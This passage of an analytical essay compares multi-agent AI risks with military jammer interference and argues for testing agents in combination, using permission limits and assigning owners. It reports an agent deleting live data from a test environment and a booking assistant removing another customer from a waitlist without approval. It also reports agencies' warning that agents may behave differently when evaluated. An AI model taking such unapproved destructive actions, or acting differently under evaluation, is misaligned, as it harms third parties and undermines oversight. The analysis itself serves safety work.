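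"Will" is too strong, though. Suppose an agent shares its environment with 50 other systems and has a 1 percent chance of a harmful interaction with each. Without testing, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. Reliable tests of 40 of the pairs would cut the chance of an undiscovered harmful interaction to about 10 percent. Even incomplete testing can therefore reduce the risk substantially if it covers combinations of systems.

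### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is true of nearly every useful agent, because an agent without access to anyone's email, files or databases can do little. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, consulted companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). They found that organisations rarely connect agents to each other on purpose, but that agents working for different employees may still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Similarly, Warlock Green and Warlock Red were used together although nobody had designed them as a pair.

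There is less evidence that people test agents mainly in isolation. Hammond and colleagues claimed this in early 2025. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber-security agencies from five countries warn that current evaluations only partially capture real conditions, and they call traditional analysis of single components "insufficient". They are judging methods, and nobody seems to have counted how many organisations test an agent together with the systems around it. Such tests are probably rarest when an agent works across two companies' systems, because neither company has a copy of the other's.

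Some failures occur only when systems are combined, as the driving experiment with American and Indian road rules showed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes such failures as impossible to predict from safety evaluations of single agents. That may be true of evaluations, but an engineer can sometimes predict a clash by comparing descriptions of the two systems, without running either.

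The share of total harm that comes from combinations is harder to estimate. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents. Those agents were supposed to work together, so the figure may not apply to an agent and an old database. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, considered interactions between agents "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. The PocketOS deletion, which began with one agent's wrong guess, fits that description.

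The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents are being deployed too hastily. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, write in *Back to the Future* that early users of agents are putting features and immediate value ahead of security. But Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the experimental stage, because an organisation's risk assessors refuse to approve behaviour they cannot characterise. These accounts can both be true, since a bank may hold back an agent for months while its customers, who have no risk department to consult, install their own in an afternoon.

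Only some of the people harmed by AI agents chose the risk. Jason Lemkin chose to use Replit's agent, but the car rental firms that had to rebuild their bookings did not choose PocketOS's agent. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a smaller case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal. The user had not explicitly approved any of this, and the other customer had no say.

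The conclusion is too optimistic in one respect, because some harmful interactions may never be discovered. A crew whose radio stopped its jammer from detecting signals would probably not notice. The gym customer might have assumed that the class was full.

### Where agents differ from jammers

An engineer who knows a jammer's power, frequency and distance from a radio can use known equations to estimate the interference to within some margin, and a few measurements are usually enough to determine the actual effect. Engineers have no such equations for the effect of adding an AI agent to a company's software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may respond to identical prompts with different actions.

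A single successful test therefore means less for an agent than for a radio. If an agent causes a harmful interaction in one run out of 1,000, someone who watches 100 runs has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. They would need to watch about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. An organisation that runs the agent 500 times a day would meet the problem every other day on average. The agencies add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which was not a problem with jammers.

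Radio interference weakens with distance, but a command to delete a database has the same effect from anywhere, so protection from an agent has to come from permissions instead. Permissions can work better than distance in one way, because an administrator can completely isolate two programs on the same machine, while engineers could not do that for two antennas on the same Humvee. But permissions don't weaken a command the way distance weakens interference, so if an agent has a token that allows deletion, the deletion takes full effect.

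A jammer's side effects were unusually hard to remove because its purpose is to disrupt. Most agents can do their jobs without disrupting anything, so safeguards should interfere less with their work. Agents that compete for something scarce are exceptions, and their purpose is closer to a jammer's. For example, an agent that gets one customer into a full gym class keeps another out.

The US military had one chain of command, and it eventually put the Navy in charge of coordinating all the jammers. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings for agents by how much authority is shared. When one organisation controls every agent, it can impose a solution as the Pentagon did. When several organisations share a set of rules, as in an online marketplace, each can change only its own agents. On the open internet there may be no common authority, which resembles the civilian airwaves in Iraq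 after the invasion. The jammer case is therefore closest to the first setting, where coordination is easiest, and coordinating the jammers still took about three years.

The military also had compatibility rules before it had the jammers. AI agents have no equivalent rules, although standards exist for parts of the problem, such as proving who is making a request. This difference matters less than it seems, because many military programmes skipped the compatibility checks.

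Software's largest advantage is that an organisation can test an agent in a copy of its systems and repeat the test thousands of times, perhaps overnight. Nobody could test a jammer in a copy of Baghdad, and at ten tests a day, the rate assumed earlier for jammers, 3,000 runs would take 300 days. But a copy protects people only if the agent cannot leave it. The agent at PocketOS was working in a test environment when it deleted live data. An organisation can also start an agent with read-only access and extend that access step by step, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

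Commercial pressure is also a weaker reason to rush than soldiers' deaths. A company that delays an agent by two weeks usually loses some money or convenience. Some agents could save lives, such as by shortening waits for treatment, and their owners would have to weigh the lives at risk from delay against those at risk from haste. Even then the delay can be short, because testing in a copy doesn't depend on scarce range time.

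### An agent in a hospital's scheduling system

A hypothetical hospital adds an agent to fill gaps in its appointment book. When a patient cancels, the agent moves someone from a later date into the gap. That leaves a later gap, which the agent may also fill. On average it makes three moves for each cancellation, so three people get an earlier appointment.

The hospital already has a program that texts patients whenever their appointment date changes. If a patient doesn't confirm within 48 hours, the program cancels the appointment. It reduces missed appointments and causes little trouble while changes are rare.

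Together the two programs can form a loop. Some of the patients the agent moves do not confirm, so the older program cancels their appointments, and each cancellation gives the agent another gap to fill. If the agent makes *m* moves per cancellation and a share *u* of moved patients do not confirm, each cancellation leads on average to *m* × *u* more. As long as that product is below 1:

total cancellations for each original one = 1 / (1 − *m* × *u*)

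| Moves per cancellation | Moved patients who do not confirm | Total cancellations for each original one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 30% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 10 |
| 3 | 40% | No limit until patients run out or someone intervenes |

In the third row, nine other patients lose their appointments for every patient who cancels. Patients who rarely read text messages are the most likely to lose theirs, and none of the nine chose to have an agent manage their appointments. The better the agent is at filling gaps, the more damage it does. Someone who tested the agent in isolation would record three moves per cancellation as a success.

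Testing both programs in a copy of the system could reveal the loop, but only if the test covered enough time. Each round takes about two days, so in the third row about half of the extra cancellations happen within the first two weeks. A tester who ran the copy at normal speed for an afternoon would see none of them, but the copy's clock can be sped up.

The tester also has to guess how many patients will not confirm. If the guess is 10 percent, the formula gives 1.4 cancellations for each original one, which might look acceptable. If the true figure is 30 percent, the hospital gets 10 cancellations for each original one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, likewise concludes that simulation in general is indispensable for finding interactions that develop over time but cannot fully predict what will happen in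 use.

A trial in one of the hospital's 20 clinics would supply the missing figure while exposing roughly a twentieth of the patients.

| Fault | Would a test of the agent alone reveal it? | Would a test in a full copy? | Would a trial in one clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent often books two patients into one slot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent and the older program form a loop | No | Yes, with enough simulated time and a realistic confirmation rate | Probably, within a few weeks |
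| The agent clashes with booking assistants that patients use | No | Only if testers include such assistants | Only if enough patients there use them |
| The agent clashes with another agent that the hospital adds next year | No | No | No |

Staff could misread the loop even in live use, because the older program would record each lost appointment as a patient's failure to confirm. The hospital might then send more reminders.

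The hospital's problem is easy to fix once someone understands it. The agent could ask patients before moving them and count a "yes" as confirmation, though it would then fill some gaps more slowly. The jammers had no such easy fix. But an engineer still has to consider both programs together to find the hospital's fix.

### An inventory and a table of interactions

The Navy's database of interference problems on ships recorded both the source of each problem and the system it affected. Current proposals for AI agents focus on the source. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent not listed.

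Such a registry is useful only if the identities in it are reliable. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent's identity is often just a client ID, which gives little information about what the agent is or whom it works for. NIST describes a worse problem, in which people give agents their own passwords. A service may then be unable to tell the agent from the person, and the agent will not appear in any list.

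NIST is also planning a demonstration project on agent identity and permissions. Its draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's first stage leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so in the invented hospital it would cover the scheduling agent but not the assistants that patients use to book.

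A table of interactions might reveal the hospital's loop, which even a complete list of agents would not show because the older program is not an agent. For 12 programs, the table has 132 entries (12 × 11), because program A may disturb B without B disturbing A. Adding an agent creates 24 more. Most entries would be blank, and a small team could go through the table in a few days.

The five countries' agencies recommend a more thorough method called System Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent, then ask when each command in the system would be unsafe, for example because it comes too late or in the wrong circumstances. If they asked this about the older program's cancel command, they would have good reason to notice that it is risky just after an agent has moved the patient. The weakness of both methods is that they must be kept up to date. An agent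 that gains a new tool may need a new row in the table, much as a change of jammer settings could invalidate a radio plan.

### Testing the combination and reporting failures

Proposals for testing agents follow the Navy's approach fairly closely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise evaluating an agent with and without other agents present. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a closed environment, adding complexity gradually, and deliberately introducing faults such as delayed replies and corrupted data. In the hospital, a tester might make the text-message service fail for a day and count how many appointments disappear.

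Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, that each test needs many repetitions, and that the cost can become prohibitive. Agents also adapt to one another, so a result may become outdated even if the software doesn't change. There are no established standards for such tests. These difficulties are good reasons to test the most dangerous combinations first, but the hospital's loop involved only two programs, so finding it would have been cheap.

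Testers could use shared reports of failures to decide which combinations deserve attention. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that have already made the news. Reid and colleagues expect companies to keep less visible failures to themselves for fear of embarrassment, although those are often the most useful for prevention. The Navy could collect reports from its own ships, but nobody can require every company that uses agents to submit them.

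A useful report would also have to describe the combination of programs, naming both, their versions and the relevant settings. In the hospital's case, reporting that the scheduling agent cancelled appointments would be wrong, and readers elsewhere would learn nothing from it. The details of the combination may be hard to assemble because, as the five countries' agencies warn, records scattered across several agents can obscure which one caused a result.

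### Owners and permissions

Several proposals call for a named owner. Singapore launched a framework for agents in January 2026, and one of its four parts makes humans "meaningfully accountable", according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises research proposals to give each running AI system an identifier linked to an accountable party.

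Each agent needs an owner, but the jammer case suggests that this is not enough. Every jammer and every radio had a programme office, yet the failures occurred in the interaction between jammers and radios. In the hospital, the agent's owner and the older program's owner could each show that their software was working correctly. Someone also has to be responsible for the whole appointment book and have the authority to change both programs. A manager can quickly assign that job within one organisation, but assigning it across organisations requires an agreement, and on the open internet there may be no one to make that agreement with.

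Permissions have received more technical work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that carry explicit limits. When an agent passes a credential on, it can keep or tighten those limits but not loosen them. However, a model may still choose the original limits, and it may choose them badly. *AI Identity* (2026) found that existing standards are adequate when a person delegates to one agent but do not address longer chains, in which that agent delegates to another and so on.

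Withdrawing a permission can be complicated too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authority remains valid. This avoids interrupting other people's work, but the agent may keep running after a manager withdraws one permission in an emergency.

There are serious objections to relying on permissions. Booth and colleagues themselves ask how to limit an agent to the access it needs when its actions can't be fully predicted. A reader commenting on NIST's post argued that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. The hospital's agent, for example, needs permission to move appointments, and that permission covers every move in the loop.

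A limit on totals would work better there. *Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that checks each transaction against a limit for that transaction and a limit for all of them together. If the hospital allowed 50 moves a week, the loop could still start, but the agent would stop at the fiftieth move and someone would have to find out why it needed more.

These proposals can have an effect without becoming law. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what regulators expect and what buyers require. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy an agent that its maker has not tested with the hospital's existing software.

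### Safeguards that people leave switched on

Crews turned off their jammers because they needed their radios. A safeguard on an agent can fail in the same way if it stops people from working. Human approval is the most obvious example. If the hospital's agent proposes 600 moves a day and a clerk needs one minute to check each, the checks take ten hours, which is more than a working day. The clerk will soon approve moves without reading them, or ask for the checks to stop.

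NIST calls this problem consent fatigue, and according to the post, the "secure path" in consumer services also has to be the "easy path". Reid and colleagues suggest sending people only the risky or irreversible decisions, limiting how many each person reviews, and occasionally inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If a tenth of the hospital's moves affected urgent appointments, checking only those would take an hour a day.

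Approval has another weakness, which would remain even if the clerk had less work. Each of the hospital's moves looks sensible by itself because it gives a patient an earlier date, so a careful clerk could approve them all without noticing the loop.

Replacing the clerk with a second AI model would remove the fatigue but might not add much independent judgement. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

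*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests letting an agent take tentative steps while it waits for approval, with a way to undo them if approval is refused. This would save people from waiting and works well for a draft or a database change, but not once the effects have left the computer. The hospital can restore an appointment in its records, but the patient may already have cancelled a day off work. The agenda also calls for research into how organisations handle agents' permissions in practice, including the workarounds their staff use. The Army would have benefited from similar research in 2004, when it could tell from its records how many jammers it had sent but not how many were switched on.

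The simplest safeguard, recommended by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. This is sound advice, but a hospital might well have put moving appointments in that category, because the danger came from a second program that was not in the task description.
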